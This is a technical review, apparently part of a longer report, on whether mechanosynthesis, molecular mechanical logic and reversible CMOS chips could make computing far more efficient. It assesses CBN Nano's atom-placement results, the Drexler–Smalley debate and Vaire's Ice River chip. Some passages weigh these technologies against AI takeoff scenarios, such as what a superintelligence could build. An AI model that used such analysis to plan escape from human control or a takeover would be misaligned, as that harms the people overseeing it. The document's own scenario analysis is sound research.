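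The simulation shows that thermal noise does not rule out reversible mechanical logic at gigahertz speeds. Its beads represent no particular chemical structure, so it does not describe a molecule that a chemist could make. It also leaves out the energy lost in the clock, on the assumption that one clock would drive many circuits and the loss would be spread across them. In a full computer, the clock would have to recover nearly all the energy it supplied to the circuits.

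Nobody has reported building a molecular rod-logic gate, lock or balance. Merkle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no working system of their kind existed, and Seet and colleagues wrote that chemists could not yet make molecular mechanical gates efficiently. The links-and-joints design received a US patent, *Mechanical computing systems*, in 2020, but a patent does not require a working device. Rintamaki judged in 2024 that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* held up well enough to be interesting, but found only a handful of relevant experiments.

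The closest demonstrations are much simpler than a computer. Freitas describes a 1996 experiment at IBM in which a microscope tip pushed ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. The same year, another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and operated it with an atomic force microscope. Neither device could compute on its own, because a far larger instrument had to make every move.

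Engineers could make the links-and-joints design at a larger scale with existing methods, but it would lose its advantage over silicon. Merkle and colleagues estimate that a chip 2.8 centimetres square, with parts two micrometres wide, could hold the mechanical equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. To outperform modern chips, a mechanical computer would need parts about a thousand times smaller.

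## Whether machines could build atom by atom

Rod logic and the links-and-joints computer both need parts a few nanometres across, with nearly every atom in its intended place. No chip factory can make such parts. The designers rely on mechanosynthesis, the forming of chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. For decades, most of the evidence for it came from calculations. Since December 2025, the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has reported experiments that add and remove a few atoms at a time by mechanosynthesis. These experiments bear on a dispute that goes back to 2001.

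### One mechanosynthetic step

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and a chemist controls the outcome by choosing the ingredients, temperature and solvent. In mechanosynthesis, a machine also controls where the molecules meet and which way they face.

CBN's machine is a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. A standard one holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and applies a voltage, so that a small current crosses the gap. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, which lets the microscope map the surface atom by atom. The tip can also move atoms, but its user seldom knows exactly which atoms are at its end. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, dealt with this by reversing the arrangement. Their moving probe ends in a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres wide, and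 the surface opposite carries scattered, tall molecules of known structure. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the terrace and can also react with it.

The molecule is a rigid adamantane cage with one germanium atom in place of a carbon. Three legs attach it to the surface below. Two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports transferring the pair of carbon atoms to a chosen spot on the terrace.

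1. They prepare the site. Hydrogen atoms cover the silicon and keep it from reacting. Voltage pulses remove two of them from opposite sides of a trough in the surface, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. They activate the tool. Away from the site, a higher voltage knocks off the iodine cap and exposes a reactive carbon atom.
3. They line up the site with the molecule to within a fraction of an atom's width and set the voltage to zero, so that no current drives the reaction.
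4. They bring the two surfaces together and apart again, going 50 picometres deeper each time (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), until the carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms.
5. They pull back. The carbon pair now joins the germanium to the silicon, and the growing gap strains this link until the germanium–carbon bond breaks. The loose end of the pair then bonds to the other silicon atom.
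6. They inspect the site with a fresh molecule.

The fourth step works at 4 kelvin, where molecules have almost no thermal energy, because squeezing the molecules together removes the energy barrier between them. Barrera and colleagues calculated this effect for a simpler reaction, in which the activated tool takes a hydrogen atom from the silicon. The transfer releases about 2 electronvolts. At a larger separation, the hydrogen would have to cross a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts, over 3,000 times kT at that temperature. As the gap narrows, the barrier falls to zero and the atom moves across.

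The fifth step is harder to predict. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.20 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.14 for the silicon–carbon bond. These figures very slightly favour the wrong outcome, in which the carbon comes off the silicon and stays on the tool. In the experiments, however, the germanium–carbon bond nearly always broke first. The pull could also tear the silicon atom out of the crystal. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) gives strengths of only 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts for the silicon atom's bonds to its neighbours, but three of them hold it in place.

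### From one step to a factory

Each such step adds two atoms. Drexler described a route from there to large-scale manufacturing in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News. The route starts with molecules that assemble themselves in a liquid into simple machines, perhaps with help from scanning probes. These machines give engineers limited control over where further reactions happen, which they use to build machines that give more control.

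The route ends with a desktop nanofactory. Its smallest devices would carry out mechanosynthesis, conveyors would move the products, and larger arms would join small parts into bigger ones, all under computer control. It could make all its own components, and so could build more nanofactories. Drexler stressed that developing it would take a coordinated engineering programme rather than separate research projects.

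Freitas and Merkle wanted to skip the liquid stage and work on dry diamond with a scanning probe. In 2000 they founded the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers. Its roadmap listed four problems: building diamond structures by mechanosynthesis, programming long sequences of steps, running enormous numbers of tools in parallel, and designing the factory's moving parts. In 2008 they published a computer study of nine molecular tools that could in theory build diamond and make and recharge one another. A factory that copies itself needs a set like this, because otherwise chemists would have to keep supplying it with tools.

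### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of these plans was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. His 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, argues that assemblers will never exist. The force on any atom depends on all the atoms around it, so Smalley reasoned that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom near the reaction. The fingers would not all fit in the reaction region, which is about a nanometre wide, because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would often cling to the finger that carried it and fail to come off in the right place.

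Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that none of his designs had such fingers. His tools would position reactive molecules, whose atoms are held together by their existing bonds. He added that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley argued that enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything that water would destroy, and that no living thing makes a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler's assembler worked without water, he said, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Mechanical positioning would replace the solvent and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in the right place. He expected a tool to perform about a million steps per second as reliably as a computer switches bits.

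In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction but said it would usually be the wrong one. Many atoms have to move together along a particular path, and an arm controls only a few of their movements. He doubted that more than a "very, very short list" of reactions would ever work reliably.

The finger objection applied to a machine Drexler had not proposed. The claim about water was also weak because, as Drexler pointed out, chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors from hot gases. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which he wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none had been willing to endorse this argument for them. The short list was a better objection, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations because nobody had yet built anything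 by the method.

### The 2006 review and two physicists

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether such manufacturing was feasible. The council's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, did not rule it out. It found that nobody could yet predict with confidence which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast or efficiently they would run, how many errors they would make, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experimental demonstrations.

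In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones argued that the molecular machines in cells work because they suit their surroundings. In water at room temperature, small parts shake constantly and their surfaces stick together. Proteins use the stickiness to fold into shape, and many molecular motors use the shaking to reach their next position. A diamondoid machine would have to suppress both by being very stiff and working in a vacuum. Jones thought engineers would get further by copying the cell's soft designs. He also doubted that small diamondoid parts would keep their planned shapes, because atoms at a surface tend to rearrange themselves. And he asked how raw materials would enter a sealed factory without letting in contaminants.

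Blue and colleagues have since seen such rearrangement on silicon. When they removed one atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind bonded to each other across the trough, even at 4 kelvin. A designer can allow for this if a simulation predicts it. But removing or adding an atom can change the structure around it, and a long building sequence would have to account for every such change.

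Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with probe microscopes, accepted that mechanically guided reactions were possible. Other researchers had already used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back. His objections were practical. He wanted to know which tip would act on which surface in what order, how the operator would know what was on the end of the tip, and what would happen after a mistake. A few successful reactions did not show that a machine could make almost any solid object.

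### From diamond to silicon

In 2008 a British research council gave Moriarty a five-year grant to test Freitas and Merkle's ideas. His group spent about ten months on diamond without achieving the proposed reactions. It had more success on silicon, where it used a probe to tilt pairs of surface atoms from one position to another. In 2012 it also published a study of how the state of the tip affects images of silicon at 5 kelvin, one of the difficulties Moriarty had raised. He later answered questions about experimental mechanosynthesis for *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist's essay on the nanotechnology in AI-risk scenarios.

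Freitas and Merkle's programme moved into a company, Nanofactory Corporation, which the chemist Damian Allis joined in 2008, according to his biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. For years it published mainly patent applications. Its first experimental preprint came out in August 2025 and described molecules that attach to silicon and hold out a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, ready to react (Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, 2025). Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's three main preprints since then. Its owner and the Canadian government fund the company.

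The first problem in the roadmap was building with diamond. Seventeen years after Moriarty's grant, the company was working on silicon, which chip makers and microscopists understand far better.

### What CBN has reported

The table gives the success rates for each operation. The four rows from Cowie and colleagues form a sequence that ends with two four-carbon chains side by side.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
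|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom from silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
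| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same operation, warmer | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

The largest carbon pattern is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The longest chain has four atoms, arranged on silicon in a way nobody had reported before. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

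Results on bare silicon were much less predictable. The same tool sometimes left its pair of carbon atoms on the surface and sometimes pulled off a silicon atom, which limited planned sequences to about five operations. Covering the surface with hydrogen and uncovering only the target atoms raised the success rate for adding carbon to 93%.

To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool took a silicon atom in all 163 attempts and never left carbon behind. They used it to remove about ten atoms one after another, cutting an L shape at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Some operations unintentionally dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface. In at least one case, the team saw the stray atom in an image and removed it with another tool.

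The microscope does not identify elements directly, so the researchers inferred each product from simulated images and from changes in the tool's own images after it gained or lost atoms. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image shows a detail that is missing from the real one. Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited resolution. The evidence for the basic carbon placement is stronger because other methods have produced the same structure on silicon.

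All of this comes from one company. Blue and colleagues declare patents and financial interests in the work, and they keep the underlying data private, although academics may request it. The carbon results had not been peer reviewed when Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) covered them in June. Independent assessments are scarce, and the most detailed one, Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, comes from a cryonics newsletter whose readers hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies. Even so, it is fairly cautious, and it lists replication by another laboratory among the remaining steps.

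### How much of the old dispute this settles

Allis told Future Timeline's readers in a quoted post that the controversy over feasibility "may have found its end". This is largely right about Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections. The tool carries the carbon pair as part of its structure, so releasing the pair means breaking one bond. The crystal holds the surrounding atoms in place, so no fingers are needed to hold them, and the whole process takes place in a vacuum. Biostasis concludes that in these limited systems, fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions".

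The short list has held up better. So far it contains removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a pair of carbon atoms to silicon and lengthening that pair. On bare silicon, pushing the molecules together produced something other than the intended carbon placement nearly half the time, much as Smalley had predicted. The yield in the carbon sequence was lowest in the most crowded position, beside a finished chain. Cowie and colleagues suspect that some of these failures happened because the new carbon atoms bonded to the neighbouring chain. The inside of a solid diamond part would be far more crowded.

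The list can grow, and Blue and colleagues showed that a small change to a tool can greatly improve its selectivity. But for each new capability, the company had to design a molecule, synthesise it and run many trials. A superintelligence might design the molecules much faster, but it would also need much better simulations or a laboratory in which to test its designs, because the calculated bond strengths did not predict which bond would break.

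The experiments are a start on the roadmap's first problem. An operator applies one tool at a time, and each carbon transfer uses up a tool molecule. The tools come from conventional chemistry and land on the surface at random. Nothing CBN has built is a tool or a moving part, let alone a machine that could copy itself. The molecular lock that Merkle and colleagues designed has about 6,700 times as many atoms as the X.

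Readers of the preprint raised the same difficulty in an online discussion, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (gene-h, 2026). One put practical applications more than a decade away and said that making a material in quantity would take billions of tools working at once. Another, posting under a co-author's name, considered the basic science done. He agreed that the next stage needed many manipulators, and wrote that people are not good at building them in large numbers.

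### How errors add up

If each step fails independently with probability e, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 93% success rate per step, nine steps all succeed about 52% of the time, and a hundred about 0.07% of the time. The four operations in Cowie and colleagues' sequence have different yields, which multiply to about 70%.

A part that takes a million steps has an even chance of success if (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = ½, where e is the error rate per step. This gives an e of about 7e-7, which is 100,000 times lower than the present 7%. The perfect record for removing silicon does not show that the new tool's error rate is close to 7e-7, because a tool that failed 3% of the time would still have about one chance in twenty of succeeding 100 times in a row. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is no higher than 7e-7, the company would need over four million successes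 without a failure.

These figures assume that one mistake ruins the part. If the machine can notice a mistake and undo it, it can simply try again. Suppose it manages this for a fraction r of its mistakes. The chance that a step ends in permanent failure is then

e(1 − r) ÷ (1 − er)

With e at 7% and r at 99%, this comes to about 7.5e-4, which gives a part of a thousand steps a 47% chance of success instead of practically none. Retries add little work, since the machine needs only about 1.07 attempts per step on average. For a million-step part to have an even chance of success, r would have to be about 99.999%. The steps could remain as unreliable as they are now, but inspection and repair would have to be almost perfect. CBN inspects by taking a microscope image after every approach, which is slow and would not reveal faults buried under later layers.

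A factory could also build in small blocks and throw away the bad ones. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, a million steps in a row would practically never all succeed, but a block of 100 steps would come out right about 90% of the time. The factory could test the blocks and join 10,000 good ones, which would require an error rate of about 0.007% per joining step. At today's success rate of 93% per step, this method would waste about 1,400 blocks for every good one, so the steps still have to become much more reliable. Designs with spare parts would relax the requirement further.

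Running tools in parallel raises output but does not change each part's chance of success. It may also make repairs harder. If a thousand tools moved together on one rigid frame, about 70 would fail at each step, and each failure might need a different correction. The tools would therefore need separate controls, or the factory would have to discard whatever the failed tools were making.

Without many tools working in parallel, though, the method could never make a useful amount of hardware. Drexler's benchmark processor weighs 1e-16 kilograms, about as much as 5 billion carbon atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take 2.5 billion steps. At one step a minute, a single tool would need about 4,800 years. At the million steps per second that Drexler hoped for, it would need 42 minutes, but one such processor is far too small to matter. Making a gram of them in a day would take around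 300 billion tools working at that speed, which is why the proposals depend on factories that can build more factories.

### What living cells prove

Defenders of molecular manufacturing often reply that nature already does it. Drexler reminded Smalley that molecular machines in living things regularly build more molecular machines, despite thermal motion and quantum uncertainty. A bacterium in good conditions can copy itself in about 20 minutes.

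Cells also show that error correction can reach the necessary level. An enzyme that copies DNA inserts a wrong letter perhaps once in 100,000. It checks each letter and removes most of the wrong ones, and other enzymes repair most of the rest, leaving about one error in a billion letters. This is hundreds of times lower than the error rate of 7e-7 needed for a million-step part. Checking DNA is easy, however, because each new strand lies against an old one that acts as a template. A block of diamondoid has no such template, so its builder would have to compare it with a stored design.

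Biology shows that molecular machines can follow instructions, correct their mistakes and reproduce. It gives less support to the nanofactory, which Drexler described as mechanical, not biological. A ribosome repeatedly forms one kind of bond, between amino acids that drift to it through water, and the finished chain folds largely by itself. No known cell assembles stiff parts in a vacuum. The mail-order protein route in the takeoff scenarios requires a transition from soft machines to stiff ones, and biology offers no example of that transition.

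It offers no proof against it either. Cells don't make transistors, and people make them by the trillion.

Biology is also a limited example for computing hardware, because by Cannell's estimate the brain is only about as efficient as the best chips of 2026. An AI that learned to build everything a cell can build would still need the stiff machinery, or some other new device, to compute far more efficiently than silicon does.

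## Reversible logic in electronic chips

Engineers can also build reversible circuits from ordinary CMOS transistors in existing chip factories, without molecular machinery. These circuits recover the energy stored on their wires instead of turning it into heat. Projected savings reach a factor of 4,000, but the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own energy-recovering power supply saved about 30%.

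### Computing without erasing

A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and each combination of inputs gives a different combination of outputs. The Toffoli gate, a standard example, has three inputs, A, B and C. It passes A and B through unchanged and flips C only when A and B are both 1.

| A | B | C | A out | B out | C out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
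| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Applying a Toffoli gate twice restores its inputs, A, B and C. If C is 1, the third output is the NAND of A and B, so Toffoli gates can carry out any digital computation. If B is 1 and C is 0, the third output is a copy of A.

The gate also passes on A and B even when no later stage needs them, and these unneeded values pile up in a long computation. Landauer thought they would soon fill the memory and make a reversible computer useless, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing information.

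1. The computer runs the calculation forward and keeps a record of everything that an ordinary computer would overwrite.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares the rest of the method to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every trace of the walk.
3. It runs the calculation backward, which undoes the record step by step. Only the input, the copied answer and blank memory remain.

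The method takes about twice as long as the original calculation. It also needs enough memory for the whole record, so a calculation that overwrites one bit in each of a billion steps needs a billion extra bits.

Bennett later showed how to use less memory in exchange for more time. The computer splits the calculation into segments and saves its state at the end of some of them. To advance two segments, it runs the first, runs the second from the saved state, and then undoes the first to free the memory holding that state. Counting the undoing, this takes three runs. If the computer then treats each pair as one longer segment and repeats the method, ten levels of pairing cover 1,024 segments with only 11 saved states. This takes 3¹⁰ runs, or about 59,000, which is 58 times the original 1,024. Other ways of dividing the work save less memory but add less time.

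### Recovering the charge

Reversible logic saves little energy if the circuit still charges its wires abruptly. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V in this way loses ½CV² as heat, whatever the transistor's resistance.

Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually instead. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, derive the loss. If the voltage rises steadily over a time T, the current is CV/T. A current I turns I²R of power into heat in a resistance R, so the heat over the whole ramp is

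(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

The formula holds when T is much longer than RC, the time the wire takes to respond to a change in the supply. The loss is then 2RC/T times the loss from abrupt charging.

For example, take a transistor with a resistance of 10 kilohms, a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a supply of 0.7 volts and a ramp of 1 nanosecond.

- RC is 10⁴ × 10⁻¹⁵, or 10 picoseconds, a hundredth of the ramp.
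- Abrupt charging loses ½ × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.49, or 245 attojoules.
- The ramp loses 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.49, or 4.9 attojoules.

The saving is fifty-fold. The supply voltage stays only about 7 millivolts above the wire's throughout the ramp, so little energy is lost as the charge flows. Lowering the supply voltage just as slowly returns the charge with the same small loss.

The logic has to be reversible so that the charge can return to the supply. Before the circuit connects a wire to the supply, the two must be at nearly the same voltage, so the switches need a signal that depends on whether the wire holds 0 or 1. That signal can come from the inputs that produced the bit or from a later copy of it. If the circuit has already overwritten both, it has no safe path for the charge and loses it all at once. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, notes that erasing a bit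 in practice therefore takes the energy of a full switching event. In the example, that is about 85,000 times the Landauer limit.

### What reduces the saving

Longer ramps increase the energy lost to leakage, because the transistors have more time to leak. Suppose the example gate leaks 0.7 nanowatts on average and its clock cycle has four equal parts: charging, holding, recovering and waiting. The table compares this gate's loss over a full cycle with the 490 attojoules that a conventional gate loses when its output rises and falls once.

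| Ramp time | Lost in the two ramps | Lost to leakage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 9.8 aJ | 2.8 aJ | 39-fold |
| 2 ns | 4.9 aJ | 5.6 aJ | 47-fold |
| 10 ns | 1 aJ | 28 aJ | 17-fold |

The best ramp time is about 2 nanoseconds, and slower ramps waste energy. Better transistors help only gradually, because the maximum saving grows with the square root of the reduction in leakage. Cutting leakage a hundredfold would raise the maximum saving tenfold.

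The power supply also loses energy. It has to take the charge back and deliver it again in the next cycle, usually with a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between a coil and the chip's own capacitance. If the supply loses 1% of the energy in each cycle, the saving can never exceed a hundredfold, however slowly the logic runs. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, most of them with coils outside the chip. It adds that nearly as much power flows into a reversible chip as into the original CMOS chip. The chip's power wires therefore still have to carry large currents, and the saving appears only in the power that the resonant supply draws from the main source.

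Reversible circuits need more transistors too. In the family of circuits that Łukowski and colleagues studied, each gate produces both a result and its opposite, and an inverter has six transistors instead of the usual two. Half of the 22 gates in their circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers only delay signals until the right phase of the clock.

One of the two outputs also charges and discharges in every cycle, even when the result stays the same, whereas a conventional gate uses switching energy only when its output changes. If a conventional gate's output went through one full cycle every ten clock ticks, the ideal fifty-fold saving would shrink to fivefold. If the extra transistors then doubled the capacitance, the saving would fall to 1.25-fold, because the energy lost in a ramp of fixed length grows with the square of the capacitance.

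Some losses do not depend on speed. In these circuits, the charge returns through a transistor controlled by the gate's own output. That transistor stops conducting once the voltage falls below its threshold, and the gate loses the remaining charge. With a threshold of 0.3 volts and a supply of 0.7, this loss alone would limit the saving to about elevenfold. Łukowski and colleagues also found that both outputs start to charge before the gate settles, and that complex gates trap charge between their transistors.

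They simulated the circuits in a 16-nanometre process and found savings of up to about fivefold, at reduced clock speeds and raised supply voltages. Replacing an ideal power supply with a simulated oscillator changed an inverter's energy use by less than 2% at 3 gigahertz. In an earlier study, Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) estimated a tenfold saving with a pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors, and predicted savings of up to about 10,000-fold from future transistors with low leakage.

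### Trading speed for energy

As long as losses in the ramps dominate, running a circuit at half speed halves the energy of each operation, so a chip at half speed draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one at full speed and together draw half its power. Hannah Earley, who in 2022 proved that even a reversible computer must release some heat when it runs at a finite speed, makes the same calculation in an interview with FirstPrinciples. The arrangement suits AI because a neural network requires many similar multiplications that separate circuits can do at the same time. Reasoning that has to proceed one step at a time would take longer.

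Whether it saves money depends on the price of chips and electricity. Suppose an adiabatic chip costs K and uses electricity worth E over its life at full speed. Running s times slower for the same total output takes s chips, so the cost is

sK + E/s

Total cost is lowest when the chip runs s = √(E/K) times slower, so slowing down saves money only if the electricity (E) costs more than the chip (K). A chip that costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt for four years uses about $3,500 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving its speed would save $1,750 of electricity but require a second $30,000 chip to do the same work. If the chip cost $350, running it about 3.2 times slower would be cheapest and would cut the total cost from $3,850 to about $2,200.

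The owner of a site with a fixed power supply may have to slow its chips even when they are expensive. Doubling the site's output would take four times as many chips, each running at half speed and using a quarter of the power. A tenfold increase would take a hundred times as many, because the number of chips grows with the square of the gain in output. Reversible logic therefore increases the demand on chip factories while reducing the demand for power.

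Earley's relationship between heat and speed also affects how a computer's performance grows with its size. Heat can leave only through the surface, so a conventional computer in a cube ten times wider can release 100 times as much heat and do 100 times as much computation. A reversible computer can use its whole volume, which holds 1,000 times as many gates. If each gate runs at about a third of its former speed, it releases a tenth of the heat per second, so total heat again rises 100-fold while computation rises about 316-fold. The reversible computer's advantage grows with size, but all the gates still have to be manufactured.

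### The Ice River chip

Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company that has built a reversible test chip called Ice River. In May 2025, Vaire had about 20 employees and had raised $10 million, according to *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, 2025). Its claim of a 50% saving was based on simulations at the time, and the first chips were still on their way from the factory.

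Ice River uses a 22-nanometre process, several generations behind the best AI chips. Its logic consists of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a line. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised.

In August 2025 tests, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, gives recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at a data frequency of 500 megahertz.

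In Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, the recovery factor R is the energy that the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that becomes heat. A conventional circuit has an R of 1. The share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/R:

- 1.77 means that the capacitor array recovered 43.5%;
- 1.41 means that the adder recovered 29%;
- the 50% in the simulations corresponds to a factor of 2.

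The reported 30% saving therefore matches the adder. The capacitor array did better because it does no logic and mainly tests the power supply.

The comparison may still overstate the chip's advantage. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the baseline as a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. If that driver powered the same reversible adder, the comparison leaves out an ordinary adder, which has fewer transistors and might use less energy than the reversible adder with either driver. Earley told Clarke that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power use and area as well as energy recovery, which suggests that the first was not yet competitive.

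The figures come from Vaire, and no outside laboratory appears to have published measurements of the chip. Two outside engineers commented on it for Science News. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University called the result "quite exciting" but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs a computing company, said Vaire was much closer to a practical reversible chip than anyone had been before.

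Vaire has not announced results from a second chip. A list of articles on its website runs to September 2026 and includes interviews and an award for Earley, but no new hardware. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early chips as a proof of concept. Vaire has said it wants to raise the data frequency to 1 gigahertz.

### The projection of 4,000 times

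The most optimistic figure, a 4,000-fold reduction in energy use, comes from Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT and Sandia National Laboratories and is now a senior scientist at Vaire. It appears in the headline of Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025). Hacker News user mikepfrank, apparently Frank himself, explained that the number comes from an analysis that includes some benefits of scaling, and that detailed circuit simulations had shown savings of about this size. He added that the resonator limits the savings in practice.

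Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes similar simulations. In a 350-nanometre process, a conventional circuit would lose over 10 femtojoules per device in each cycle and the reversible version as little as 2 attojoules, a raw gain of up to 5,000 times. After allowing for more complex circuits, Sandia still expected to save over 99% of the energy, a gain of at least a hundredfold. Its researchers had also designed a resonator to recover over 99.9% of the signal energy and were still testing a chip they had made with a 720-stage shift register.

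| Case | Evidence | Energy use reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Ice River, adder | Company's measurement | 1.41 |
| Ice River, capacitor array | Company's measurement | 1.77 |
| 16 nm circuits, Łukowski and colleagues | Simulation | up to about 5 |
| 32 nm model, Hanninen and colleagues | Model | about 10 |
| 350 nm circuits with overheads, Sandia National Laboratories | Simulation | over 100 |
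| Frank's projection | Analysis and simulation | up to 4,000 |

The simulations give different results partly because they model different circuits. Sandia used a design that avoids the losses that slower ramps cannot remove, with large, old transistors that leak little. The 16-nanometre study used a simpler design at gigahertz speeds. Frank's figure may well be attainable in a circuit that runs slowly enough, but the circuit's usefulness also depends on its speed.

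Cutting the example gate's energy use 4,000-fold would require about 7,000 times less leakage, ramps of 160 nanoseconds and a power supply that lost well under 0.025% of the energy in each cycle. The clock would run at 1.6 megahertz, so matching one conventional 1-gigahertz chip would take about 640 of these chips, even if each had as many working gates as the original. Using all the power of the 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips to do 4,000 times as much computation would take about 100 billion of them. Transistors with lower resistance would allow faster ramps and reduce the number of chips needed, but chips with a large gain in energy efficiency would still be much slower.

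A superintelligence could probably speed up some of this work. Vaire's engineers designed Ice River partly by hand because they lacked suitable software, and *RENESIS* already converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones automatically. The field has also been small. Quanta Magazine reports that it lost support in the early 2000s, when ordinary chips were improving so fast that industry saw no need for an alternative. Slow progress so far is therefore only weak evidence that the remaining problems are hard.

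Even perfect reversible logic would not reduce the energy used by external memory. At the 31 to 56 picojoules per byte that Lee and Bruck's figures imply, reading 7 terabytes per second would take between 220 and 390 of the Maia 200's 750 watts. If everything else on the chip used no energy, a program that needed data at this rate would run only 1.9 to 3.5 times more efficiently.

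## Analog, in-memory and neuromorphic accelerators

In-memory computing does arithmetic where the data are stored, which reduces the energy spent on external memory. Reversible logic does not reduce that energy. Other specialised chips save energy by working only when a signal arrives, or by using random noise to draw samples. Existing factories can make all of these chips. The best working arrays perform about ten times as many operations per joule as the Maia 200, but the gains for complete systems have been much smaller.

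### Why neural networks suit special hardware

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights, called a matrix, and adds up the products for each output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights and needs one multiplication for each. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, matrix multiplications dominate the computation, according to *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025). A chip that does little besides matrix multiplication well can therefore handle most of a transformer's computation.

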